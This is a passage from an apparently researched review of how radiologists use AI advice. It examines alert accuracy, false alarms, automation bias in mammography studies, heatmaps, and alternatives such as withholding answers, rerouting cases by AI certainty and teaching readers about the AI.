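Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, had been more sceptical. Among 140 radiologists from the same dataset, they found that neither years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, familiarity with AI tools nor skill without AI reliably predicted who would benefit. They measured skill by the gap between a radiologist's stated probabilities and the experts', not by yes/no accuracy. When the reanalysis used a list of 140 radiologists supplied with their code, neither accuracy nor calibration was a significant predictor.

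Yu and colleagues also identified an error that can make less skilled radiologists seem to gain more from AI. A radiologist who does badly on some cases by chance will probably do better on the next reading, with or without AI. The researchers found a strong relationship between initial skill and improvement when they measured both on the same cases, but it was no longer significant when they used separate cases. The reanalysis also excluded each case when measuring the radiologist's skill for that case. The AI's error did predict the benefit, since inaccurate predictions made radiologists perform worse. An alert that identified these predictions could therefore be useful to radiologists regardless of experience.

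### Three explanations and what they imply for alerts

Non-radiologists might use AI advice differently from radiologists because they are less skilled, less able to check the AI, or less aware of their own limits. These differences often occur together, but each has different implications for alerts.

Less skilled readers give more wrong answers without AI. This explanation has the most direct support, because the fracture and dental studies measured how readers performed without AI and found that the less experienced gained from using it. It explains why correct advice helps them, but not why they would be worse at recognising wrong advice on cases they could have read correctly themselves.

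Checking a suggested finding is a partly separate skill from spotting it unaided. A physician who would never have found a small collapsed lung may still recognise it once a box marks the spot, or may see that the box contains only the edge of a rib. The experiments with chest X-ray advice suggest that radiologists are better at checking than other physicians, because their ratings and decisions depended more on whether the advice was right. But neither experiment reports what each physician would have answered without advice, so the radiologists may have rejected more wrong suggestions because they could already make the right diagnosis themselves.

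There is even less evidence on whether clinicians know when they are likely to be wrong. Gaube and colleagues found that non-radiologists, like radiologists, were less confident when they were wrong, which suggests that they are at least partly aware of their limits. The dental study suggests that AI may weaken this awareness more in less expert readers, but it did not test the difference. The reanalysis statistically separates skill from calibration, but it covers only radiologists and measures calibration only on average. A radiologist who is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time would therefore count as perfectly calibrated, even though her confidence does not distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones.

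Researchers could separate the explanations by asking radiologists and other physicians for a diagnosis and a confidence rating before showing them the AI's advice. They could then compare physicians who started with the same answer and the same confidence. If non-radiologists still abandoned more correct answers when the AI was wrong, lower skill alone could not explain it, and poorer checking would become more likely. Randomly adding an alert to some cases would show which group it helps.

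Until someone runs such an experiment, the formula for the gain in accuracy gives a rough idea of what to expect. We again assume that one case in ten carries an alert, and that the alert changes how often readers keep their own answer by ten percentage points. We also assume that on cases with a low-confidence alert, the AI is 55% accurate, a radiologist 75% and another physician 60%. On cases with a high-confidence alert, the assumed figures are 97%, 95% and 85%.

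| Extra correct answers per 1,000 cases | Radiologist | Other physician |
|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence alert | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| High-confidence alert | 0.2 | 1.2 |

With these made-up figures, the low-confidence alert helps the radiologist four times as much as the other physician, because her own answer is more often right when she falls back on it. Even if he responded to the alert twice as strongly, he would gain only one correct answer per 1,000 cases. The high-confidence alert helps him more than her, because he makes more errors that the AI can correct.

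## False alarms, and AI errors that come without an alert

In the worked examples so far, which assumed plausible figures, an alert usually added between 0.2 and 3 correct answers per 1,000 cases. A gain this small is easily lost, so the fifth premise is that false alarms, and misplaced trust in the AI when there is no alert, don't cancel it out.

### Counting alerts in 1,000 scans

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 scans are out of distribution. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 ordinary scans gives 19 true alerts and 49 false ones. One that catches only 10%, as Mahalanobis distance did with skin lesions from another dataset, gives 2 true alerts and the same 49 false ones. Even with the better detector, nearly three in four alerts are false, because ordinary scans are so much more common.

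The AI can be right about a scan even when an alert correctly flags that scan as unusual. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of ordinary scans and 60% of unusual ones, and makes 57 errors in total.

| Per 1,000 scans | Detector catches 95% | Detector catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on unusual scans | 19 | 2 |
| Alerts on ordinary scans | 49 | 49 |
| Alerts on scans the AI got wrong | 10 | 3 |
| AI errors without an alert | 47 | 54 |

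With the better detector, the AI is still right on 58 of the 68 flagged scans, or 85%. A reader who is also right on 85% of scans, both unusual and ordinary, would gain nothing on average by relying on the AI less when an alert appeared. If the alerts made her ten percentage points more likely to keep her own answer, she would gain about half a correct answer on the unusual scans and lose about half on the ordinary ones. If the AI were right on 87.5% of the unusual scans, as the adult chest software was on children's X-rays, it would be wrong on only about five of the 68 flagged scans, and responding to the alerts would make her slightly less accurate.

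A radiologist can benefit from correct alerts without being misled by false ones if she can tell which are false. She can see why a child's X-ray triggered an unusual-input alert, and can disregard the same alert on an unremarkable adult X-ray. It is harder to judge an alert caused by a scanner missing from the training data, because the image may look normal to her.

Developers can reduce false alerts with a stricter cut-off. Flagging 1% of ordinary scans instead of 5% would leave about ten false alerts, but the detector would usually catch fewer unusual scans too. The ratio of true to false alerts also depends on how common unusual scans are. If 200 of the 1,000 were unusual, the better detector would give 190 true alerts and 40 false ones. A hospital in that position should probably look for a different model instead of accepting an alert on nearly one scan in four.

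The same arithmetic applies to alerts that flag a finding. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looked for blockages in the large arteries of the brain, a cause of stroke. Over four weeks in one emergency department, it detected both blockages among 48 patients and had a specificity of 92%. These figures imply about four false alerts, so about two in three alerts were wrong. The manufacturer had reported that 95–98% of alerts were right, in groups where about half of the patients had a blockage, compared with 4% at the hospital.

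The radiologists thought the program was inaccurate, and the hospital stopped using it. The radiologists were right that most of its alerts were false, but the program performed as advertised. Scaringi and colleagues therefore attribute the radiologists' opinion to a cognitive bias, and recommend giving radiologists figures based on a prevalence similar to their own. Such figures would be equally useful for anomaly alerts.

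### Alert fatigue

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards et al., 2017) cites research in which clinicians overrode 49–96% of the alerts from decision support systems. The paper distinguishes two possible causes. Clinicians may receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones (cognitive overload), or they may respond less to an alert the longer they have been exposed to it (desensitisation).

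They tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, which covered 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference, and their response to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

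These results favour overload over desensitisation, but the evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who received many reminders with clinicians who received few, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. They also used repetition as a stand-in for uninformative alerts, because they could not review more than a million alerts by hand. However, in an earlier study that they cite, clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

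If overload is the main problem, anomaly alerts alone are unlikely to cause it. A radiologist with the caseload of those interviewed in Thailand would see about two a day from either detector in the table, whereas the primary-care clinicians typically received about three reminders per visit. But a radiologist who uses ten AI programs, each with its own detector, could see about 20 anomaly alerts a day in addition to the finding alerts.

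False alarms could still do harm at a lower volume. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and overlook the true ones. But *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision rather than fatigue. A radiologist who follows the AI despite an alert makes no mistake on the 58 flagged scans that it read correctly. The harm comes from following it on the ten it misread, so a hospital would need to track overrides on those ten separately.

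Complaints are not a reliable measure either. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff interviewed reported less fatigue from unhelpful alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

### A survey of 65 teleradiologists

The most relevant evidence on how radiologists react to false alarms comes from alerts that flag suspected findings on scans. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national service. All of them had access to a program that marks suspected bleeding inside the skull.

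| Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| False-positive alerts are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| The extra time spent reviewing false positives outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| Frequent false positives make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my interpretation | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my initial impression | 3.1% |
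| I would recommend continued use | 29.2% |

The two-thirds who did not say that false positives outweighed the benefits include those who answered "neutral", so they didn't all necessarily find the program worthwhile. Participation was voluntary, and radiologists with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Brain imaging specialists agreed more often than the others that the time outweighed the benefits (52% against 24%, p = 0.03), perhaps because they needed the program less.

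An earlier evaluation of the program in the same service helps explain the complaints. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) covered 61,704 scans, 2.7% of which showed a haemorrhage. The program detected 75.6% of the haemorrhages, but only 21.1% of its alerts were correct. Radiologists took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read a falsely flagged scan, compared with 8 minutes 38 seconds for other scans without a haemorrhage. Over 4,464 false alerts, the extra time adds up to about 77 hours. The alerts may not have caused all of this delay, since features that mislead the program, such as calcifications and changes after surgery, may also slow radiologists.

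Only 3.1% of respondents trusted the AI in a disagreement. This distrust is largely reasonable, rather than a sign of severe under-reliance. If four in five alerts are false overall, the proportion will be even higher among scans where a radiologist has already looked and seen no blood. A radiologist who generally distrusts the alerts can still benefit from them if she looks again each time. About a third of respondents (35.4%) agreed that the program made them less likely to overlook a subtle haemorrhage on a busy shift.

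Several of these problems would also apply to anomaly alerts. Most alerts will be false if the problem they are meant to detect is rare, reading them takes time, and they may make a radiologist who has read a scan correctly doubt herself. Some respondents also complained that the program's output sometimes arrived after they had finished with a scan, and an anomaly alert that late would be useless too.

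But the two kinds of alert differ in the consequences of a false alarm and in how radiologists learn that it was false. A radiologist can check a finding alert against the scan but not an anomaly alert, so she may not learn until much later, if at all, that the AI was right despite the anomaly alert. She may therefore lose faith in anomaly alerts more slowly than in finding alerts, or she may dismiss them sooner because she has nothing to check.

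A false anomaly alert might also take little of a radiologist's time, because it only prompts her to rely on her own reading, which she has to do anyway. A physician who depends on the AI would lose more, because the alert would deprive them of sound help. A radiologist who ignores a true finding alert may miss a haemorrhage, whereas one who ignores every anomaly alert is mostly back where she would have been without them, unless she is still reassured when no alert appears.

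### Wrong answers with nothing to mark them

Even the better detector in the table gives no alert for 47 of the AI's 57 errors. A low-confidence alert would catch some of these, but readers would have to notice the high-confidence errors themselves.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well radiologists catch AI errors. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that guides the next step in care. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

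| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group gave the correct category on fewer than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. The columns compare different mammograms, and the radiologists did not grade any of them without suggestions, so part of the gap may exist because some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to grade. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

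According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing the system's confidence as one possible safeguard. This could help when the AI gives a wrong answer with low confidence, but a high confidence score could make a wrong answer more persuasive.

Experienced readers may resist a wrong mark more easily than they notice a missing one. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. On scans where the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. They could inspect the marked artery and see that it was normal, but readers have no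 such place to check when the AI overlooks an abnormality.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking to study such omissions. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI program. The program marked any region it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, among them 14 cancers that the program had missed.

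On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it (p < 0.01). A typical reader found ten of them without AI, but only five or six when using AI that had not marked them. Because the readers found more of these same cancers without AI, this is stronger evidence of harm than a comparison between different mammograms.

On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. Taib and colleagues interpret this as "reduced search effort", in a passage of the full paper quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers missed so many more cancers. They may also have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

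On 14 mammograms without cancer where the program had marked something, however, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Simply following the AI should have produced more false positives. Readers were apparently less inclined to recall patients in the second round, whether the AI had wrongly marked something or missed a cancer. They may have dismissed their own suspicions wherever the AI had marked nothing, which would explain fewer recalls in both cases. But no one did the second round without the AI, so some of the shift might have occurred without it.

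*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another mammography study, found a similar shift. AI support lowered radiologists' sensitivity by 7% and raised their specificity by 28%, both in relative terms, while average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds. Whether patients benefit from lower sensitivity in exchange for higher specificity depends on how many have cancer and how harmful an unnecessary recall is.

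Searching less outside the marked areas can also be efficient. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, while spending more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Taib and colleagues selected cases to study the AI's errors, so their results show what can happen when the AI misses a cancer but don't measure whether it helps or harms across an ordinary caseload.

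### Heatmaps as a safeguard

A heatmap could help readers catch errors that come without an alert if it showed that the AI's answer had a poor basis. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan that tested this. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, then with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps. At least a month passed between sessions. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category.

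| Radiologists followed the altered recommendation | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| When they saw it before deciding | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| When they saw it after a first reading | 33.9% | 17.2% |

The heatmaps appeared to halve the errors. The least experienced readers improved most in absolute terms, and their error rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0% when they saw the recommendation first. Even with heatmaps, the most experienced readers followed about one in six altered recommendations.

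The benefit may be smaller in practice, partly because the heatmaps always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice and had more experience with the AI's mistakes. A statistical model that adjusted for other factors gave an odds ratio of 0.56 for recommendations seen before deciding, which would lower the 36.1% to about 24%, not 18%.

The way the researchers created the errors may also have made the heatmaps more useful for spotting them. If they changed the recommendation but kept the original heatmap, the two would sometimes not have matched, and an attentive reader could have noticed. When a model makes a real error, the heatmap and the answer come from the same faulty computation. The heatmap may then highlight the spot that misled the model and make the error more convincing.

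Other experiments are less encouraging. Radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had a heatmap but still followed many of the AI's wrong suggestions. In the larger chest X-ray experiment described earlier, physicians who saw boxes around the supposed disease moved towards the AI's answer faster, whether or not it was right. A heatmap probably protects readers only when it looks wrong to them, which is also when an alert for an unusual explanation would be most likely to appear.

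### When no alert appears

In the example of 1,000 scans, the absence of an alert gives a radiologist little reason to trust the AI more. With the better detector, 932 scans have no alert, and the AI is right on 95.0% of them, compared with 94.3% of all scans. With the weaker detector, the difference is negligible. A radiologist who is used to anomaly alerts may still assume that the AI can be trusted when there isn't one.

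An alert can also be missing because the software failed. In the teleradiology service, the haemorrhage program returned an error on 5.48% of scans (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024, *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*). If an anomaly detector failed in the same way and the display didn't show the error, a scan it had never checked would look the same as one it had found normal.

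The evidence on whether a lack of alerts reassures readers is mixed, and it comes from alerts that mark findings. Taib and colleagues' results suggest that readers search less, or dismiss what they see, when the AI has not marked a cancer. But readers' gaze changed measurably only when the AI was wrong. If a lack of marks reassured them in general, their gaze should also have changed on normal mammograms that the AI correctly left unmarked. The test included only six of these, too few to rule out such a change.

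Among the 65 teleradiologists, only four (6.2%) agreed that they tended to examine a scan less thoroughly when the AI labelled it negative. Del Gaizo and colleagues interpret this cautiously, because people may not want to admit to this, even anonymously. The reading times offer some support for the radiologists' answers. Scans without a haemorrhage took an average of 8 minutes 25 seconds to read before the service introduced the program, and those it did not flag took 8 minutes 38 seconds afterwards. So the radiologists did not speed up, though they could have spent the same time looking less carefully. The study used the radiologists' reports as the reference standard, so it could not count haemorrhages that both they and the program had missed.

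Extra trust in unflagged answers can make a reader more accurate. If the AI is right on 95% of unflagged scans and she is right on 85%, she would improve by deferring to it more often. But she may also stop reading carefully and miss findings that the AI missed and she would have caught. In the earlier example, recognising every false alert would gain her only about one correct answer per 2,000 scans, and one additional mistake per 2,000 unflagged scans would cancel that gain.

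None of these findings directly shows how readers respond to the absence of an anomaly alert. The experiment by Radensky and colleagues could not reveal harm from misplaced reassurance, because the AI was right on every X-ray without an alert in the alert set. Researchers could test for this harm directly by giving one group of radiologists an AI with anomaly alerts and another the same AI without them. Both groups would read the same unflagged scans, including some the AI got wrong. If the group with alerts accepted more of these errors, the absence of an alert would be the likely reason. The researchers could tell a third group how many errors the detector misses, to find out whether that warning keeps them from becoming less careful.

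## Withholding the AI's answer, rerouting the case or preparing the reader

An anomaly alert leaves the reader to judge how much to discount the AI's answer on each flagged case. The same signal can be used without requiring that judgement. A program can withhold its answer when the signal points to a problem, or a hospital can let the AI decide the cases where its certainty is high and send the rest to radiologists. A third option, which needs no signal for each case, is to teach readers beforehand what the AI does well and badly.

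### Refusing to answer

Cohen, Bertin and Frappier (2019) describe *Chester*, a free, browser-based chest X-ray program that gives no prediction for images too unlike its training data. They prefer not to process such images because they can't measure the model's accuracy on them. They compare this to a radiologist who declines to diagnose an image outside her speciality.

Chester checks each image with a second network, trained to compress and rebuild chest X-rays. This network rebuilds an X-ray of a hand poorly, for example, and Chester refuses any image that differs from its rebuilt version by more than a cut-off. When Cohen and colleagues compared each original with its rebuilt version pixel by pixel, children's chest X-rays looked about as unusual as photographs of everyday objects. A measure called structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness, separated the two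 groups.

Cohen and colleagues had wanted the model to handle the children's X-rays, 5,232 images from a hospital in Guangzhou, but the detector tended to flag them. To check whether these were false alarms, the researchers also ran the disease model on the flagged images. Its predictions became more accurate as they tightened the cut-off, though fewer images remained. The detector's score therefore carried some information about errors, as the first premise requires. A simpler version of the detector was better at recognising unusual images overall, but the version they chose was better at keeping the images on which the model did well.

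Withholding the AI's answer works like an alert that every reader obeys. In the earlier example of a low-confidence alert, the reader gained 3 correct answers per 1,000 cases when the alert made her keep her own answer ten percentage points more often. If she would otherwise keep her own answer in 70% of disagreements with the AI, withholding raises this to 100% and gains 9 correct answers per 1,000 cases.

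The losses grow in the same way. Suppose a physician who is right on 70% of children's chest X-rays uses the adult software that was right on 87.5% of them, and keeps their own answer in 70% of disagreements. If the software refused every X-ray, the physician would make about 52 more mistakes per 1,000 X-rays. Refusals that protect a paediatric radiologist from unneeded advice can therefore deprive a less expert physician of a better answer.

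Radensky and colleagues contrast Chester's approach with advice they take from the 2015 study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan. According to that advice, a program should show its suggestions at every level of confidence so that users learn what it can and can't do. Two of the six physicians Radensky and colleagues asked wanted no suggestion when the AI was less reliable.

A doubtful answer teaches the reader something only if she later finds out whether it was right, and with chest X-rays she often won't. This weakens the argument that withholding such answers deprives readers of a chance to learn. A reader who sees only the AI's better answers will also form an accurate impression of those answers, which are the only ones she can follow. The argument is stronger when the detector is poor and withholds many sound answers, because readers can't notice or complain about answers they never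 see. A program could show the withheld answer once the reader has committed to her own, which would preserve the chance to learn but also give her a reason to change her mind.

Cohen and colleagues did not test Chester with readers, so their results concern the model's accuracy and not anyone's decisions.

### Letting the AI decide only when it is certain

Rerouting goes further than withholding because it removes the radiologist from some cases. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release, describes a test of this approach by Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands, where two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In their strategy, the AI scores each exam for the probability of cancer and estimates its own uncertainty. If the AI is certain, its score alone determines whether the woman is recalled for further tests. Otherwise, two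 radiologists read the exam as usual.

The separate estimate is necessary because, as Verboom explained, neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the score itself is not always a good guide to certainty. Her team compared eight measures of uncertainty, according to HealthDay's *AI Mammography Interpretation Model With Uncertainty Quantifications Can Reduce Radiologist Workload* (2025). They settled on the entropy of the mean score for the most suspicious region. For a yes/no prediction with probability p, entropy is

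**H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)**

Entropy is 0 when the probability p is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. It is 0.47 at 10% and 0.97 at 40%.

The data came from 41,469 exams of 15,522 women, screened in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Screening found 332 cancers, and another 34 were found between screening rounds (interval cancers). The researchers divided the women into two equal groups, chose the thresholds on one and tested the strategy on the other.

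| | Two radiologists read every exam | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The uncertainty estimate separated the AI's better predictions from its worse ones. The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on exams where it was certain and 0.87 on the others. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so radiologists would still have read a larger share of their mammograms.

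This was a retrospective simulation in which the researchers combined the AI's new decisions with those radiologists had made years earlier in routine screening. It therefore assumes that radiologists would read the remaining 62% of exams as they had before. In practice they would know that the AI had been uncertain about all of these exams, which might make them more careful or more inclined to recall. The researchers also measured the saving in exams rather than hours, and uncertain exams may take longer to read.

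Verboom told AuntMinnieEurope that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was uncertain about (Allegretto, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). This overlap makes an alert less useful, but it affects rerouting less, because two radiologists already read these difficult exams and would continue to do so under the hybrid strategy.

The numbers may not apply in other countries. In an interview with AJMC (2025), Verboom pointed out that most mammograms in the United States are read by only one radiologist. There the AI would have to match one radiologist instead of two, but each exam it took over would save only one reading.

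### Errors that nobody sees

Rerouting doesn't depend on the second and third premises of the argument for alerts. When the AI is certain, no radiologist reads the exam, so there is no one to inform or persuade. When it is uncertain, radiologists read the exam without the AI's answer, so automation bias towards that answer can't arise. The fourth premise becomes the question of whether the AI does as well on average as radiologists on the exams it takes over, which researchers can answer from old records.

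An alert can be useful as long as flagged answers are wrong more often than others. But rerouting requires much more, because the unflagged answers have to be good enough to stand without a second look. The Stanford monitor for haemorrhage detection shows how hard this is, since all five of its networks agreed with the product on almost a quarter of the product's errors.

In the Dutch simulation, the AI would have been certain but wrong about a 52-year-old woman with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. One of the original radiologists had also graded the breast as normal, but the other suspected cancer, and arbitration led to her recall. RSNA presents her cancer as the only one found at screening that the hybrid strategy would have missed, but the reported sensitivities suggest slightly more missed cancers. On the roughly 7,900 test-group exams that the AI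 would have decided because it was certain, it detected 85.4% of cancers and the two radiologists detected 88.9%, a difference of nearly three cancers. The true miss rate is uncertain with counts this small, since even one missed cancer in 7,900 exams is compatible with a rate of one in 1,400.

The AI's confident mistakes have to be weighed against the mistakes radiologists make. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the better detector left 932 scans without an alert, and the AI was wrong on 47 of them. Suppose a radiologist who is right on 85% of these scans sees the AI's answers, keeps 70% of her own when they disagree, and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. She would correct about 28 of the 47 AI errors, but she would also keep about 93 wrong answers of her own where the AI was right. Letting the AI decide would add the 28 errors and remove the 93. Rerouting therefore leads to far fewer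 errors here, but only because the example makes the AI ten points more accurate than the radiologist on ordinary scans. If both were 95% accurate, the two numbers would be about equal, and rerouting would save the hospital time without improving accuracy.

Patients may not regard the two kinds of error as interchangeable. Verboom noted that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Under the strategy her team tested, the AI alone would also have made 19% of the recall decisions. The researchers, quoted in AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography Practical Applications*, suggest a more cautious version in which the AI decides alone only when the score is low and its certainty is high. Sending the AI's recalls to radiologists as well would add only four or five exams per 1,000 to their workload. This would meet the objection to machines recalling women, but more than a third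 of women would still have no radiologist look at their mammogram.

### Trials that sort by risk

Verboom's team was planning a prospective study when their paper appeared. Christian Leibig and colleagues had earlier tested a system that also referred mammograms to a radiologist when the AI was uncertain, using 1,193,197 past mammography studies, as Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* reports. The prospective trials closest to this approach sort mammograms by the AI's estimate of cancer risk and do not separately measure its uncertainty.

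A Spanish trial published in March 2026 let the AI clear low-risk exams by itself, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the results for 31,301 women. With the AI strategy, the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, while detected cancers rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The increases occurred in ordinary mammography but not in tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast.

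According to the trial's abstract, on cancer.fr, the researchers applied both strategies in parallel to the same women. Two radiologists therefore gave every exam a standard reading and could find cancers in exams that the AI had cleared. This makes the comparison safer and more informative than a simulation, but the trial did not expose women to the AI's unchecked decisions. The higher detection rate must come from the AI's support on the exams that radiologists read under the AI strategy, which is a different intervention from clearing exams without a reading.

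In a larger Swedish trial, at least one radiologist still read every exam. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which the AI sent each exam to one or two radiologists and helped them find cancers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Workload fell by 44% with AI. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports that the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI and that false positives were no more common. Interval cancers are an especially useful outcome for rerouting because they include cancers that screening missed. But the trial can't show how many cancers would be missed if no radiologist read some of the exams.

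### Teaching radiologists about the AI first

The remaining option is to teach readers about the AI without changing the display. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) tested two tutorials with 20 physicians from seven Dutch hospitals, nearly all radiologists or radiology residents. Both tutorials used three CT scans to explain what an AI for lung nodules could do and where it went wrong. In the "reflective" tutorial, physicians also answered four questions and received feedback.

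Each physician then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the AI's output. The AI marked nodules, classified each as benign or malignant, and gave its confidence. Half of the participants also saw a description of each nodule's size, solidity, margin and location. Two radiologists had written the descriptions, but these participants believed the AI had produced them.

On an 11-question test about the AI, the average score rose from 5.7 before the tutorial to 8.6 after it (p < 0.001). The reflective version of the tutorial did no better than the plain one, and using the AI on seven scans did not raise scores further. Radiologists apparently don't learn a program's limits quickly by using it, at least not from seven cases without feedback. However, the study had no group without a tutorial, so some of the improvement may come from taking the same test twice.

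Although understanding improved, Ewals and colleagues found no significant difference in physicians' behaviour between the tutorials or between the two kinds of output. Physicians changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, their estimate of malignancy in 32 and their advice on follow-up in 12. The number of assessments with correct follow-up advice rose from 94 to 100. Because every scan came from a patient with cancer, physicians who simply became more suspicious after seeing the AI would also have appeared to improve.

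Trust fell among physicians who saw the nodule descriptions (p = 0.02), but not among the others. This is a rare case of extra information about an AI making people trust it less. Some physicians had noticed that the AI gave different predictions for nodules with similar descriptions. The researchers think the drop may have been appropriate, because the model may really have been inconsistent. But the descriptions did not come from the model, so the mismatch can't show whether the model's reasoning was at fault.

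The confidence display also shows why physicians might need a tutorial before any alert. A "high confidence" prediction of malignancy meant a 38% chance that the nodule was malignant, and "low confidence" meant 25%. These labels were correct relative to the model's other predictions, but a physician who took "high confidence" to mean "probably cancer" would be wrong in most cases. A green box around such a prediction would make this misunderstanding worse. Participants said the percentages were hard to interpret.

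### Showing radiologists their own record

Knowing how an AI's record compares with her own may matter more to a radiologist than general knowledge of the AI. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* with eight practising radiologists who looked for cancer on prostate MRI scans. Biopsies supplied the correct answers. In the first experiment, each radiologist diagnosed 75 cases alone, then gave a final diagnosis after seeing the AI's yes/no answer and its outline of any suspected tumour. The radiologists were 63.2% accurate alone and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI alone reached 69.3%.

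The two ratios proposed by Schemmer and colleagues can be calculated from the paper's counts. The radiologists initially disagreed with the AI in 181 of 600 readings. They adopted its answer in 29 of the 109 disagreements where it was right (27%) and kept their own in 64 of the 72 where it was wrong (89%). The ratios add up to 1.15, which is above 1, so the radiologists had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Their larger problem was under-reliance, since they rejected 80 right answers from the AI and accepted only 8 wrong ones.

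At least 30 days later, the same radiologists saw a summary of their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with its help, and had to answer a question about the summary before continuing. They then diagnosed 100 cases with the AI's answer on the screen from the start. On the 50 cases that appeared in both experiments, their accuracy with the AI was 64.7%, compared with 65.7% the first time. The AI's own accuracy was 70.0%.

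Chen and colleagues report that radiologists followed the AI somewhat more in the second experiment, which they attribute to showing its answer first. But the feedback was introduced at the same time, so the design can't separate the two effects. The feedback could have had no effect, or the two changes could have worked against each other. The radiologists' ratings afterwards give little sign that they were convinced by the numbers. Their average rating of the AI's accuracy was 2.4 out of 5 after the first experiment and 2.1 after the second, and their trust fell from 3 to 2.5, although the AI had outperformed them on average.

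Even a radiologist who believes summary feedback of this kind can learn from it that she should follow the AI more often, but not on which scans. In Lee and See's terms, the feedback can correct her average level of trust without improving its resolution. A better average would still have helped these eight radiologists, because always following the AI would have made them about three points more accurate. But several of their comments were requests for information about individual cases, including a probability of malignancy, which the interface did not show.

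### How the options compare with alerts

| | Who decides when the AI's answer is doubtful | AI is wrong and nothing marks it | AI is right but the signal marks it as doubtful | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Reader, who sees the AI's answer | Reader may catch the error | Reader may reject a right answer | Experiment with 33 radiologists, no significant effect on accuracy |
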